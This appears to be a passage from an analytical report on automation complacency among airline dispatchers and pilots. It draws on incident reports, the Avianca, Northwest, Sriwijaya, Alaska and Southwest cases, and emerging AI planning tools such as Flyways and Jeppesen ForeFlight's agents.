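Dispatchers have begun to discuss the risk. According to the Airline Dispatchers Federation's *Aviation Safety InfoShare* (2026), a session on Southwest's experience with this software covered the challenge of "maintaining professional curiosity in highly automated environments". A panel at the same conference discussed how to avoid complacency. These sessions suggest that people in the industry are worried, but they are not evidence that dispatchers at Southwest or elsewhere have missed more errors.

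### What pilots say they do

Pilots have had longer to develop habits for supervising automation. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) draws on a survey of 273 pilots at a major airline, all experienced in highly automated aircraft, that included open questions about how they dealt with automation. Many said they deliberately distrusted it. One treated it like a student pilot, and another assumed it would fail to level off at the right altitude. Pilots read changes aloud so the other pilot would look too, compared fuel and arrival times with the plan at each point on the route, and switched to simpler settings or flew by hand when programming the computer became too demanding.

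About 85% of the pilots surveyed in Bhana's article said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed. But a pilot whose job included checking other pilots wrote that most of those he flew with did not back up the automation with basic instrument readings. Both statements could be true, since pilots can fly by hand often and still check the instruments poorly when the automation is on. The article does not compare the survey answers with what the pilots did in flight. Only 105 pilots answered the general question about automation, probably those with the strongest views, and a third of them raised the loss of flying skills.

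Some of these habits would suit dispatch. At Huang and colleagues' airline, pilots reported their position and remaining fuel at points along the route, so a dispatcher could compare those figures with the plan even when the software had raised no alert. Reading changes aloud would help less, because the other person responsible for the flight is in the cockpit. Switching the automation off is hardly practical for a dispatcher with 20 flights in the air. A pilot flying by hand controls one aircraft and can feel it respond, whereas a dispatcher would have to do the calculations by hand.

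No comparable survey of dispatchers' trust in their software seems to have been published. Such a survey would cost little to run, and it would be more useful if it also recorded how often the same dispatchers opened flights that had no alert.

### Dispatchers' own incident reports

Dispatchers can report problems confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. *Operational Control* (Rosenkrans, 2016) lists miscommunication, task saturation and technical failures as the main themes of dispatchers' voluntary reports. *ASRS Dispatch Safety Issues* (Doyle and Hooey, 2019) describes several reports about system failures in more detail.

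In one incident, the airline planned a computer outage and then announced that it was cancelled. The dispatcher worked normally for three hours before learning that a captain had been trying to call for 30 minutes. The phone system was down, but the dispatcher could not distinguish the failure from a period without calls. Nobody had programmed the back-up phones properly.

In another incident, the text-message link to all the airline's aircraft failed for more than eight hours, but the airline did not ground any of them. Take-off and landing times stopped arriving automatically, company email also failed, and someone entered position reports incorrectly. A back-up program still displayed flights, but according to the report dispatchers could not tell whether some were airborne.

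Three dispatchers reported a failure that disabled flight planning, fuel calculations and flight following for 20 to 25 minutes. They asked the airline's hub to hold all departures, but about five minutes later they heard that the director of operations had told the hub to let the flights go. The dispatchers had legal authority to stop a flight, but it was of little use once the director had overruled them, at least for those few minutes. They also said that poor training on the back-up programs had made the problem worse.

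Back-up equipment can fail too. During an outage of more than an hour, one airline's screens locked up, so a dispatcher could not open the program meant for such emergencies. The back-up laptops did not work either. A colleague eventually connected a personal computer to the company's system through a mobile phone.

Doyle and Hooey chose these cases for a talk about outages, so outages may not be the most common problem. People tend to notice and report outages, whereas a dispatcher who accepts Providence without thinking of the fog doesn't know there is a problem to report.

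### Why the reports cannot give an error rate

The number of reports depends on more than the number of errors. If dispatchers make E errors, notice a share n of them and report a share r of those they notice, the number of reports is

E × n × r.

Complacency lowers the share of errors that people notice, so a control centre where people have stopped checking may look safer in incident reports than one where they check carefully. As an invented example, suppose one airline's dispatchers make 1,000 errors a year, notice 20% of them and report half of those, which produces 100 reports. If dispatchers at another airline make 2,500 errors, notice 10% and report a fifth of those, they file only 50 reports.

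Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (2013) listed 176 airline reporting programmes that sent it data electronically. Doyle and Hooey counted 263 programmes by 2019, including 46 for dispatchers. More programmes make reporting easier, which can raise the number of reports even if errors become rarer. Several people may also report the same event, as the three dispatchers did.

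The number of dispatchers is uncertain. Rosenkrans gives about 21,000 at 47 US airlines, an average of nearly 450 each, but the very large airline that Huang and colleagues visited had up to 100 in its control centre. Rosenkrans's figure may include people who hold a dispatcher certificate but do other work. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of flights or plans.

### Estimating the errors nobody noticed

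Field studies capture the phone calls, failed printers and awkward software that experiments leave out, but observers and people who file incident reports can record only the errors that somebody notices. An airline could estimate some of the rest by having two experienced dispatchers separately review the same sample of old flight plans. Suppose one finds 20 flawed plans, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20, so the 15 are probably about half of all the flawed plans, or about 30 in total. Together they found 25, leaving about five that both missed.

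The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, and it leaves out flaws that nobody could detect by reading the plan. The airline could find some of these in its own records by comparing the weight in every released plan with the load planners' final weight. This would identify every flight that, like Flight 482, left with fuel planned for the wrong weight, even if nobody noticed the error.

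## Accidents and system failures

After a serious accident, investigators can recover the flight plan, messages and recordings, which show much of what people had in front of them and when. In the five cases below, people on the ground often lacked information, could not reach the crew, or had more work than they could do by hand. Trust in software is seldom the best explanation for what went wrong there. In one case, the control centre stopped every departure within minutes of the first sign of trouble.

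### Avianca 52: the alternate that was always Boston

On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 from Medellín, Colombia, ran out of fuel near New York's Kennedy airport, and 73 of the 158 people on board died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), a computer in Paris had produced the flight plan and sent it to the airline's dispatcher at 6:47 a.m., more than eight hours before take-off.

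The plan named Boston as the alternate. Airline staff told investigators that the computer listed Boston for every flight to Kennedy, whatever the forecast, partly because its distance made the fuel figure conservative. That day, both the old forecast in the crew's papers and the current one put Boston below the required minimum for an alternate. Syracuse and Buffalo had acceptable forecasts, but neither was in the papers.

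This resembles the choice of Providence for Flight 482, except that a person could see why the software had picked Providence that day. The investigators did not establish whether the Medellín dispatcher compared Boston's forecast with the minimum. The spaces for meteorology and navigation in his training records were blank, so he may not have known how to judge the forecast. Automation bias and poor training are both possible explanations.

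The default alternate, Boston, had rarely mattered before. Between January 1989 and February 1990, Avianca flew from Colombia to Kennedy about four times a week and diverted five times, or roughly once in 47 flights. Only one of those diversions went to Boston. A dispatcher who never questioned the alternate would therefore have had little chance to learn that it was a bad choice.

The plan also understated the aircraft's weight. The NTSB reported that the aircraft was more than 4,000 pounds over its planned take-off weight, but that figure seems to compare its weight at the gate with the planned weight on the runway. Allowing for the fuel burned in taxiing, the excess was about 2,900 pounds. The aircraft and its load were lighter than planned, so the excess was all fuel, and this error did the flight little harm.

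Nobody at Avianca followed the flight after take-off. The airline did not follow its US services, and the US rules for foreign airlines did not mention the practice. A contractor's dispatcher in Miami looked up the weather and traffic at Kennedy in case the crew called, but there is no record of contact between the dispatcher and the crew. The Medellín dispatcher went off duty at 8:30 p.m. New York time. By then the aircraft was in the last of three holding patterns, which together delayed it by 77 minutes.

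A dispatcher with the right figures could have warned the crew early. After the accident, Pan Am's dispatch office calculated that a 707 needed 14,100 pounds of fuel to fly from Kennedy to Boston and hold there for 30 minutes. Avianca's flight engineer had recorded 17,000 pounds at 7:42 p.m., and the aircraft burned about 9,100 pounds an hour while holding. Its fuel therefore fell below 14,100 pounds at about 8:01, even without counting the fuel needed to reach Kennedy. The crew told controllers at 8:46 that they could no longer reach Boston.

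Pan Am's own dispatchers faced the same fog and delays that evening, and they were doing this kind of work. Recordings show them updating their flights on the weather, the available alternates and the fuel needed to reach them, and agreeing on when each flight would divert.

The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the crew's poor fuel management and failure to declare an emergency. The contributing factors it listed included the crew's failure to use a dispatch service, the FAA's poor traffic management and the lack of standard terms for low fuel. Helmreich's *Anatomy of a system accident* also analysed both the crew's performance and hidden weaknesses in the wider system. A finding reproduced in the FAA's *NTSB Findings* (2022) divides responsibility for the old forecast more fairly, stating that nobody gave the crew the latest one and they did not ask for it. After the flight left, the problems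 on the ground were missing information and a lack of communication, rather than a dispatcher trusting a display too much.

### Northwest 188: messages without a sound

On 21 October 2009, an Airbus A320 bound for Minneapolis flew past the city at 37,000 feet because its pilots, with their laptops open, were absorbed in a conversation about crew scheduling. The plane landed safely. The times below are in US Central time and come from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

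| Time (p.m.) | Event | Minutes since last radio contact |
|---|---|---|
| 6:57 | Crew acknowledges a new radio frequency but never switches to it | 0 |
| 7:24 | A controller realises that the flight is not answering | 27 |
| 7:26 | The controller asks a manager to call the airline's dispatchers | 29 |
| 7:32 | Dispatch sends its first text message to the cockpit | 35 |
| 8:01 | Aircraft passes the last programmed point and continues straight ahead | 64 |
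| 8:11 | Dispatch sends the last of at least eight messages | 74 |
| 8:12 | Crew calls in, on a Canadian frequency | 76 |

The dispatchers had a legal duty to monitor the flight's progress, but until about 8:01 it was on its planned route, so a tracking display would probably have shown nothing unusual. Only air traffic control knew that radio contact had been lost. According to MPR News' *NTSB* (2009), a news report on the investigation, a controller who called the dispatch office to pass this on heard a recording that the number had changed, let the new number ring 10 to 20 times, tried again, and then spent a few minutes on hold.

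Each message from dispatch made a green light in the cockpit flash for 30 seconds and then stay on, but there was no sound. The data link confirms that a message has reached the aircraft, but not that anyone has read it. The pilots did not realize where they were until a flight attendant called to ask about the arrival time. After the incident, Delta, which was merging with Northwest, said it would let dispatchers add a sound to certain messages.

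The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (2009), pointed out in its submission to the investigation that there was no written policy for a loss of contact between an airliner and its dispatcher. The union had an interest in drawing attention to failures outside the cockpit, but the missing policy is relevant because without one, each dispatcher has to decide how long to keep sending texts before trying something else.

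The NTSB used the word "complacent" to describe the air traffic controllers. Airliners lost contact as often as several times in an eight-hour shift and nearly always regained it quickly once dispatch sent a message, so controllers and their managers expected the same this time. One manager saw that the aircraft had been transferred electronically to the next centre and assumed that someone there was talking to the crew. Under an FAA order, controllers were to treat an aircraft as possibly suspicious after five minutes without contact, but the duty manager at Minneapolis learned of the problem only about 20 minutes after the flight had entered the centre's airspace.

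### Sriwijaya Air 182: a fault that had been fixed many times

Among these cases, the clearest official mention of automation complacency concerns pilots. On 9 January 2021, a Boeing 737 leaving Jakarta rolled out of control and hit the sea, killing all 62 people on board. The safety website SKYbrary summarises the Indonesian investigation in *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*.

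The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, tried to reduce power during the climb. The right lever stuck, so the autothrottle pulled the left one back further to compensate. Over roughly a minute, the left engine fell from about 86% to 35% of its rated speed while the right engine stayed at climb power. A monitoring circuit should have switched the autothrottle off but acted too late, possibly because a sensor on the wing gave it too low a reading. The aircraft had been turning right, as the crew had asked, and then began to roll left.

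The pilots first received an alert that the aircraft was banking too steeply when it had reached 37 degrees to the left. The captain turned the control wheel further left, perhaps because he thought the aircraft was still turning right. The instruments had been showing the roll, the uneven engine thrust and the changing heading, and the thrust levers had moved apart. The investigators concluded that the pilots had enough time to notice these signs.

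The investigators were cautious in explaining why the pilots did not notice. AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* reproduces the official wording, which says that complacency and confirmation bias "might have led to a decrease in active monitoring". The Daily Star's *2021 Sriwijaya air crash* adds that investigators found the situation in the cockpit hard to analyse because the captain's voice was not recorded. SKYbrary, however, quotes him repeating an altitude, which another microphone presumably picked up.

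The captain's history makes the finding harder to interpret. In March 2020 he commanded a flight on which the same aircraft rolled 41 degrees to the left, probably because the same automatic cut-off was slow. If he understood what had happened, he had good reason to watch the thrust levers closely. His failure to do so would then look worse, and blind trust in the autothrottle would be a less likely explanation for it.

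People on the ground had a different chance to prevent this accident. Pilots had reported autothrottle problems on the aircraft 65 times in eight years, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Prolonged and Unresolved’ Problem*. Mechanics responded to almost half the faults by cleaning electrical connectors and returning the aircraft to service, but the cause was friction in the mechanism. The aircraft had also recorded seven cases of uneven thrust that pilots had not entered in the technical log. The airline analysed data from only a small proportion of its flights and downloaded none for three months.

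A 737 can legally fly without a working autothrottle because pilots can move the levers by hand, according to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022). A dispatcher who knew that the Sriwijaya Air plane's autothrottle fault kept returning could have asked for the autothrottle to stay switched off. But a fault that mechanics have signed off as repaired normally disappears from the list of open defects, so the dispatcher probably saw no sign of it. The airline's hazard reporting system contained no reports from dispatchers. The investigators thought it more likely that the airline had not encouraged staff to use the system than that dispatchers had seen no hazards.

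### Alaska Airlines: 22 minutes without departures

On the morning of 26 January 2023, two Alaska Airlines 737s leaving Seattle for Hawaii scraped their tails on the runway, six minutes apart. AviationPros' *After Alaska Airlines Planes Bump Runway, a Scramble to ‘Pull the Plug'*, reprinted from The Seattle Times, relies largely on accounts from the airline's own staff. An update to the software that sends take-off data to the cockpit had made aircraft appear 20,000 to 30,000 pounds too light, an error of 12% to 20% for jets weighing 150,000 to 170,000 pounds. The pilots took off with too little thrust and raised the nose too early.

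When Bret Peyton, the director of operations on duty, heard about the second tail strike, he did not know the cause, but he called the chief dispatcher and grounded every Alaska Airlines flight in the country. Meanwhile, several crews had told dispatch that their weights looked wrong. Staff switched off the automatic transmission of the data, had crews request it manually, checked that the calculation itself was sound, and let flights resume after 22 minutes. The permanent repair took about five hours.

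Neither the software supplier's tests nor the software had caught the fault, which appeared only when many aircraft used the system at once. Some pilots caught it by recognising that a weight was too low for their flight, and Peyton caught it by recognising that two rare events in six minutes were unlikely to be a coincidence. Each Hawaii crew knew about only one tail strike, so only someone on the ground who heard about both could see the pattern. The dispatchers in the earlier incident reports had a similar view of the problem but less power to act on it, and their director of operations overruled their request to hold departures.

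The crews' checks worked less well. Of the 727 flights Alaska operated that day, 30 took off with wrong data. Before departure, the first officer reads out each figure and the captain confirms it, which catches typing mistakes but not errors in the original message. To catch those, the crew relies on a rough judgement of whether the numbers look about right. An Alaska captain told the newspaper that the data is accurate "99.8% of the time". That is one error in 500, the same rate as in the earlier hypothetical example about flight plans, and it gives crews very little practice at finding errors.

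Even so, 30 failures do not show how well pilots check. If c crews caught the error before take-off, the share caught is

c / (c + 30).

The share caught would be 14% with 5 catches and 50% with 30. "Several" could mean 5 or slightly more, and some of those crews may have noticed the error only after leaving. The article gives figures only for the two heavy jets, so the errors on other flights may also have been smaller and harder to spot.

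According to the airline and the FAA, both aircraft took off within the legal safety margins. The other 28 flights had no tail strike. The public would probably never have heard about the incident if the two Hawaii aircraft had been shorter.

### Southwest Airlines: when manual work cannot keep up

Alaska could fall back on manual requests because each request was independent of the others. Spread over 24 hours, 727 flights come to about 30 an hour. If each request took one person three minutes (an invented figure), two people could handle the average load. Southwest Airlines had a much harder problem a month earlier.

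A severe winter storm in late December 2022 forced Southwest to cancel flights at several of its largest bases, which left pilots and cabin crew in the wrong cities. Southwest's crew-scheduling software could match crews to flights after an ordinary disruption, but these cancellations came so fast that it was still assigning crews to flights whose departure times had passed. Southwest also lost track of many of its crews, who had to phone in, and some waited on hold for hours.

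Southwest's schedulers took over manually. Andrew Watterson, then the chief operating officer, told employees that the schedulers would get close to a solution, then have to start again when another disruption undid it. By the end of the holidays, the airline had cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers.

In a hypothetical example, twenty schedulers who each need ten minutes to reassign a crew can make 120 reassignments an hour. If new cancellations create 100 problems an hour, the backlog shrinks by 20 an hour, so a backlog of 600 takes 30 hours to clear. If they create 150, the backlog grows by 30 an hour and never clears, however skilled or attentive the schedulers are. Real backlogs are harder to clear because a pilot moved to one flight is no longer available for another.

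The airline can hire more schedulers in the long run, but during the crisis it can only reduce the number of new problems. Southwest did this by cutting its schedule to about a third for several days so that crews and aircraft could get back into position. Peyton's stop in Seattle worked the same way but took minutes, because the faulty part was easy to isolate and the aircraft and crews were still in position.

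Everyone in Southwest's control centre knew that the software had failed, so the staff there were not complacent. There is also no good evidence of skill loss, because even schedulers in perfect practice would have faced the same volume of work. Complacency is a more plausible charge against management, since the pilots' union told a US Senate committee in February 2023 that it had warned about the scheduling system for years. Crew-tracking programs are often among an airline's oldest systems, according to NewsNation's *Alaska Airlines resumes flights after equipment failure at a data center*. The US Department of Transportation later imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for its treatment of passengers.

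### When "complacency" is only a label

After an accident, an investigator knows which instrument mattered, but the people involved had dozens to choose from. Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who are told an outcome judge it to have been more predictable than people who are not told. In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that "complacency" often only renames what it is supposed to explain. If the only evidence that a crew was complacent is that they missed a warning, no observation could disprove the claim that they missed it because of complacency.

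The criticism is correct about many uses of the word, but it does not make complacency impossible to establish. An investigator would need to show four things:

1. The information was correct and available to the person at the time.
2. The person checked it less often than a standard set before the event required, or did not check it at all.
3. Other duties left enough time for the check.
4. The person checked less because the system had been reliable, and not because of fatigue, distraction or ignorance of the risk.

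The second condition addresses Moray and Inagaki's objection that even ideal monitoring misses some failures. The fourth is the hardest to prove, although an airline's computer logs could help. If a dispatcher opened the fuel page on every flight in January but on only one in ten by June, with a similar workload and the same rules, growing trust would be a plausible explanation for the drop.

The Sriwijaya accident meets the first condition fairly well. The instruments showed the problem, and a paper that the investigators submitted to ICAO describes their plan to study the system's behavior and cues in a flight simulator. There is little evidence for the other conditions. Nobody recorded where the pilots were looking, and they were also steering around cloud and responding to two altitude changes from air traffic control while the thrust levers moved apart. The evidence supports little more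 than the possibility that complacency played a part.

The finding about the Northwest controllers is stronger, because the five-minute rule already existed and their interviews show why they were not alarmed. It is fairest to the managers who knew that the flight was silent and waited. It is less fair to the earlier controllers in Denver, because the first condition is not met in their case. Electronic transfers had replaced the paper strips that controllers used to track each flight, which left them no standard way to mark whether a flight had checked in.

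Investigators could judge the Avianca dispatcher's choice of Boston against a clear weather minimum for alternates, but they had no evidence of whether he had checked the forecast or why he kept Boston. None of the five cases documents a dispatcher who missed a problem because reliable software had made them less watchful. Such complacency may seldom cause accidents, or investigators may rarely have had the records that would reveal it.

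### Why accidents are full of failed checks

Accident reports are poor evidence of how well dispatchers check flight plans, because an error that somebody catches does not cause an accident. Every accident that begins with a bad plan includes a dispatcher who failed to stop it, whether dispatchers as a whole catch 20% of bad plans or 99%.

Investigators can still learn from accidents which habits are dangerous, as long as they know how common those habits are on ordinary days. Suppose, using invented figures, that dispatchers skip the check on 10% of plans and find 80% of the flaws when they do check. The table shows what happens to 1,000 flawed plans.

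| | Flawed plans | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher skipped the check | 100 | 100 |
| Dispatcher checked | 900 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 |

If every missed flaw is equally likely to cause an accident, the dispatcher skipped the check in 100 of 280 accidents, or about 36%. An investigator who saw only the accidents might conclude that more than a third of dispatchers skip the check, when the true figure is 10%. The gap between 36% and 10% shows that skipping the check is risky. If dispatchers also skipped 36% of checks on ordinary days, the accidents would be no evidence of that risk.

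The table also shows that in most of these accidents the dispatcher checked the plan but missed the flaw. Disciplining people who skip checks would not help with those 180 plans, but better information, such as a current forecast for Boston, might help.

Investigators seldom know how often crews catch errors on ordinary days. After the Alaska tail strikes, for example, the airline could have counted every crew that received a wrong weight, separated those who questioned it from those who took off, and compared how busy the two groups were and how wrong their figures looked. This would reveal more about how crews check figures than the two damaged aircraft can, without the airline having to wait for another accident.

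## AI tools in airline control centres

Airlines are adding AI to the planning and alerting software that dispatchers already use. Airlines and their suppliers publish figures for the fuel and flying time the AI saves, but hardly any for how well people check its advice.

An AI tool can predict, recommend or act. For Flight 482, it could predict the fog at Boston, recommend Albany, or act by sending the new plan to the aircraft. A supplier may sell all three functions as one product and call it a decision aid, but a dispatcher has a last chance to object only if the software stops before acting.

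### Route advice at Alaska Airlines

The best-documented tool is Flyways, which Alaska Airlines has used since 2021. Before that, Alaska's dispatchers rarely designed a route from scratch. *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time* (Kahn, 2021) describes them choosing from a short list of prepared routes, such as one from Seattle to Boston for westerly winds and another for southerly winds.

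Flyways predicts where other aircraft will be and how the weather will develop, then looks for a custom route that saves fuel. Some of its components learned from past data, and others learned by trial and error in a simulation. Pasha Saleh, who ran the project for Alaska Airlines, estimates in Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* that a person would need 30 or 40 minutes to devise such a route.

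In 2021, Flyways suggested routes but could not enter them into a flight plan. Dispatchers copied the ones they liked into the airline's FAA-approved planning system. Saleh told Skift (2021) that this let Alaska avoid needing regulatory approval, because Flyways was only a decision-support tool and dispatchers could work without it. The design also has a safety benefit, because a dispatcher who ignores Flyways keeps the ordinary route and burns a little more fuel, rather than accepting whatever route the software has already entered.

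The order in which the dispatcher and the software work also matters. Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool* reports that dispatchers did their own analysis and chose a plan, and Flyways then alerted them if it found a better one. Hayes and colleagues' summary of the earlier flight-planning experiments suggests that this order does less harm than showing the computer's answer first. Alaska may have changed the order since. In *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), an Alaska manager says Flyways gathers the information into a package, which the dispatcher uses to consider options and pick a route.

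Air Space Intelligence, which makes Flyways, now also works with Delta and United. Rose reports that the FAA has given the company an $875 million contract to build a system for managing traffic across all US airspace. If the airline and government tools come to share forecasts or methods, an air traffic manager reviewing a dispatcher's route may be less likely to catch an error in it.

### Tools that do more of the work

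In April, Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026) announced an update to its airline planning software that can calculate and optimise "tens of thousands of flight plans continuously". The update checks whether airports are suitable, starts some processes automatically when events occur, and shows dispatchers the exceptions. Corendon Airlines, the launch customer, has 31 Boeing 737s and reported savings in fuel and planning time. The announcement does not explain what the Auto Dispatch feature may complete alone or who must approve the result.

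Continuous planning adds a new risk of missed errors because the software can change a plan after a dispatcher has checked it. An airline with 1,000 flights a day that recalculates each plan 20 times produces 20,000 versions, and a dispatcher might read only one version of each plan. If the dispatcher approves Flight 482's plan with Albany as the alternate at 11:30, and the software switches to Providence at 11:40 because it is cheaper, the earlier check doesn't cover the new alternate, and the dispatcher may miss the switch unless the software highlights it. Southwest's software, as Paine described it, also creates the whole plan and chooses the alternate.

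In October 2026, Jeppesen ForeFlight announced three AI agents for its Airflow platform. An agent is software that works through several steps towards a goal, such as gathering data, comparing options and preparing a change. Ryan (2026), in *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*, lists one agent that helps crew members swap trips, one that helps planners build crew schedules, and one that evaluates responses to disruptions. They can weigh fatigue, reserve crews, cost and crew connections. The company was still looking for airlines to join a development phase, with a wider rollout expected in early 2027, so the agents have no operating record to judge.

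It is unclear how much the agents will do without a person. Ryan reports that they explain their recommendations and that people remain responsible for acting on them. But in its July announcement of Airflow, Jeppesen ForeFlight promised airlines "as much or as little human control over key decisions" as their operations require. Daleo (2026), in *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight*, also reports adjustable levels of human oversight and says the company plans hundreds of agents. These accounts are compatible if the agents only make recommendations at first and airlines can later let them do more. An airline could then let the agents act on their recommendations by changing a setting, without installing new software that staff would notice.

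Jeppesen ForeFlight's separate crew-recovery tool gives controllers several workable options to compare, according to Daleo (2026), in *Jeppesen ForeFlight Adds Optimized Crew Tracking Solution*. This could help in a disruption like Southwest's in 2022, when schedulers could not keep up by hand. Staff must still check the chosen option and coordinate the change. Airways Magazine's *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* gives the example of replacing a late aircraft. Crew control has to confirm that the proposed crew can legally fly, dispatch has to assess the flight with the new aircraft, and ground teams need the new details. If conditions change during those checks, staff need to check the plan again.

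Incheon Airport in South Korea has tested an AI agent in its operations centre that reads weather warnings and news alongside the airport's procedures, proposes next steps and drafts messages to staff. In a six-month trial it cut the time to respond to a weather warning by up to 65%, according to ATC News' *Incheon Airport’s Integrated Airport Operations Center cuts weather warning response time* (2026). Not having to search for the right procedure saves officers time at no risk, but they may also have saved time by reading the warnings less carefully, and the figure does not separate the two. The trial studied airport duty officers, who do not release flights.

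| Tool | What it recommends | What it may do without a person | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyways | Routes | Predict traffic and weather; in 2021 the dispatcher had to enter the route | In use at Alaska since 2021 |
| Jeppesen Dispatch update | Routes | Recalculate plans and check airports; approval of Auto Dispatch plans unclear | Launched with Corendon |
| Airflow agents | Crew changes and responses to disruption | Depends on the airline's settings | Seeking airlines for development |
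| Crew-tracking optimiser | Several recovery options | Generate options; a controller chooses | Announced in December |
| Incheon's agent | Next steps after a warning | Read warnings and draft messages | Airport trial |

Surveys make AI sound more established than this. In *AI Takes Flight*, a talk for the airlines' trade body IATA, Macaulay says that 63% of airlines use AI in "core operations". That category could include predicting maintenance faults as well as planning flights, so the figure does not show how many dispatchers receive AI advice.

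### The Flyways record

All the performance figures for Flyways come from Alaska Airlines or its managers.

| Period | What Alaska reported |
|---|---|
| Six-month trial, before regular use began in 2021 | Possible savings on 64% of mainline flights; 32% of recommendations accepted; 480,000 gallons of fuel saved |
| 2021, after the trial | Dispatchers took the advice about half the time |
| 2023 | 1.2 million gallons saved |
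| 2024 | Over 900,000 gallons saved |
| 2026 | About a million gallons saved a year |

FLYING Magazine's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the trial percentages, quoting the airline's news release. The wording is slightly ambiguous, but Kahn also reports that dispatchers accepted about a third of the suggestions. If each flight with a possible saving received one recommendation, dispatchers used Flyways routes on about a fifth of mainline flights (0.64 × 0.32 = 0.20).

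Saleh gave Kahn two reasons why dispatchers refuse Flyways' suggestions. Flyways might suggest a route towards a storm because it predicts that the storm will have gone by then, and the dispatcher might not want to rely on that prediction. Dispatchers also know which routes the FAA prefers and expect it to reject some alternatives. Both reasons suggest that at least some dispatchers were thinking about the advice.

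Alaska expected dispatchers to accept more recommendations as they got used to the software. Later in 2021, Saleh told Travel Weekly that they accepted "about half", a rough estimate that fits this expectation. Better recommendations would raise acceptance, but so would less careful checking, and the airline's figures cannot distinguish the two causes.

Fuel savings do not show how often dispatchers accept Flyways' routes either. Alaska Airlines reported in 2024 that Flyways had found possible improvements for 55% of flights on average and had saved 1.2 million gallons the year before. Alaska Airlines' *2024 Corporate Impact Report* gives an annual saving about a quarter lower. Dispatchers may have accepted fewer routes, the airline's ordinary routes may have improved, or its flights may have changed.

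One of the newer figures also looks wrong. Rose reports that Alaska says it saves "tens of thousands of hours in the air" and about a million gallons a year. Flight 482 burns 5,000 pounds of fuel an hour, or roughly 750 gallons, and at that rate a million gallons would fuel about 1,300 hours of flying. Cutting ten thousand hours would save about 7.5 million gallons. Even if the hours are a total since 2021, the two figures are hard to reconcile.

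Dispatchers were sceptical at first, according to Bret Peyton, who grounded Alaska's flights after the two tail strikes in 2023. He told Rose it took a while to convince them that Flyways was a decision aid and would not "run rogue", but they accepted it fairly quickly after seeing its results. Their change of mind may have been entirely reasonable, but it is also what Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts. Dispatchers see the minutes saved on every good route, but they may never learn that a route they accepted passed closer to a storm than it should have.

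### Why an acceptance rate does not measure checking

The 32% acceptance rate does not prove that Alaska's dispatchers avoided complacency, even though they turned down most of the software's recommendations. Suppose two dispatchers each receive 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them flawed, and each accepts 320 (invented figures). One could accept all 20 flawed recommendations and the other none, yet both would have the same acceptance rate.

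| | Dispatcher A | Dispatcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted | 314 | 320 |
| Flawed recommendations accepted | 6 | 0 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 666 | 660 |
| Flawed recommendations rejected | 14 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 32% | 32% |

Someone who accepted 320 routes at random would accept an average of 6.4 flawed ones (320 × 20/1,000). Dispatcher A therefore avoids flawed routes no better than chance, perhaps because A accepts only the routes with the largest savings. Dispatcher B is clearly telling good routes from bad, since a random selection would have less than a one in 2,000 chance of avoiding all 20 flawed routes.

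The airline would need a lot of data to tell A from B. If two of 100 recommendations were flawed, someone who accepted 32 at random would avoid both flawed ones 46% of the time.

Dispatchers can also reject advice carelessly. A dispatcher who declines a Flyways route usually falls back on a prepared one, which they may not have checked against the weather any more closely. On a busy day, rejecting every suggestion could be the quickest way to clear the screen. This is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's terms, but a low acceptance rate would make it look like vigilance.

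To find complacency, an airline would need to record:

- which weather, wind and airport pages the dispatcher opened before deciding, and for how long
- how many other flights the dispatcher had at the time
- whether experienced reviewers, judging a sample of accepted and rejected routes without knowing the decision, found flaws in them
- how often dispatchers opened flights for which the software had raised no alert
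- how all of this changed over months of good results, and after a visible failure

Software could log most of these automatically, but the reviewers' judgement would cost money. Flyways collects reasons for rejected routes. Reasons for accepted routes would be more useful here, but a dispatcher can apparently accept a route without giving a reason.

### How language models and agents change the check

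Older planning software fails in ways that people can learn. Avianca's computer always listed Boston as the alternate for Kennedy, so a dispatcher who noticed the problem once could watch for it on every flight. A language model, software trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, can be less predictable. It might interpret 99 notices about closed runways correctly and misread the hundredth because of an unusual abbreviation. Jeppesen ForeFlight says Airflow can work with different underlying models, so an airline that switched models could also get a different set of errors.

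In a 1993 experiment on automation complacency, people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability varied, but a dispatcher who sees an AI tool fail only every few weeks has little chance to notice that its reliability has changed.

A language model can also give a fluent reason for almost any recommendation, and that reason may not be what determined the choice. The 2023 experiment on vehicle missions gives little reason to expect that explanations alone would help people reject bad advice. Airflow's supplier promises reasoning that users can audit. This reasoning would be more useful if each statement were linked to the forecast or notice behind it.

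Jeppesen ForeFlight's chief executive, Brad Surak, calls general AI "confident, but often wrong" and presents Airflow as the remedy because it uses aviation data and cross-checks its answers. This is a sales argument, but the design could well reduce errors. If it did, people would be more likely to miss the errors that remain.

AIN's *AI Powers New Jeppesen ForeFlight Features* (2026) describes ClearNotams, a tool that rewrites coded notices in plain language and keeps the original wording for verification. Its main users are pilots, but dispatchers deal with the same notices. Keeping the original is a sensible precaution, but reading both versions takes longer than reading the original alone, so the tool saves time only if people usually read just the rewritten one. In that case, the original protects them only when something prompts them to check it.

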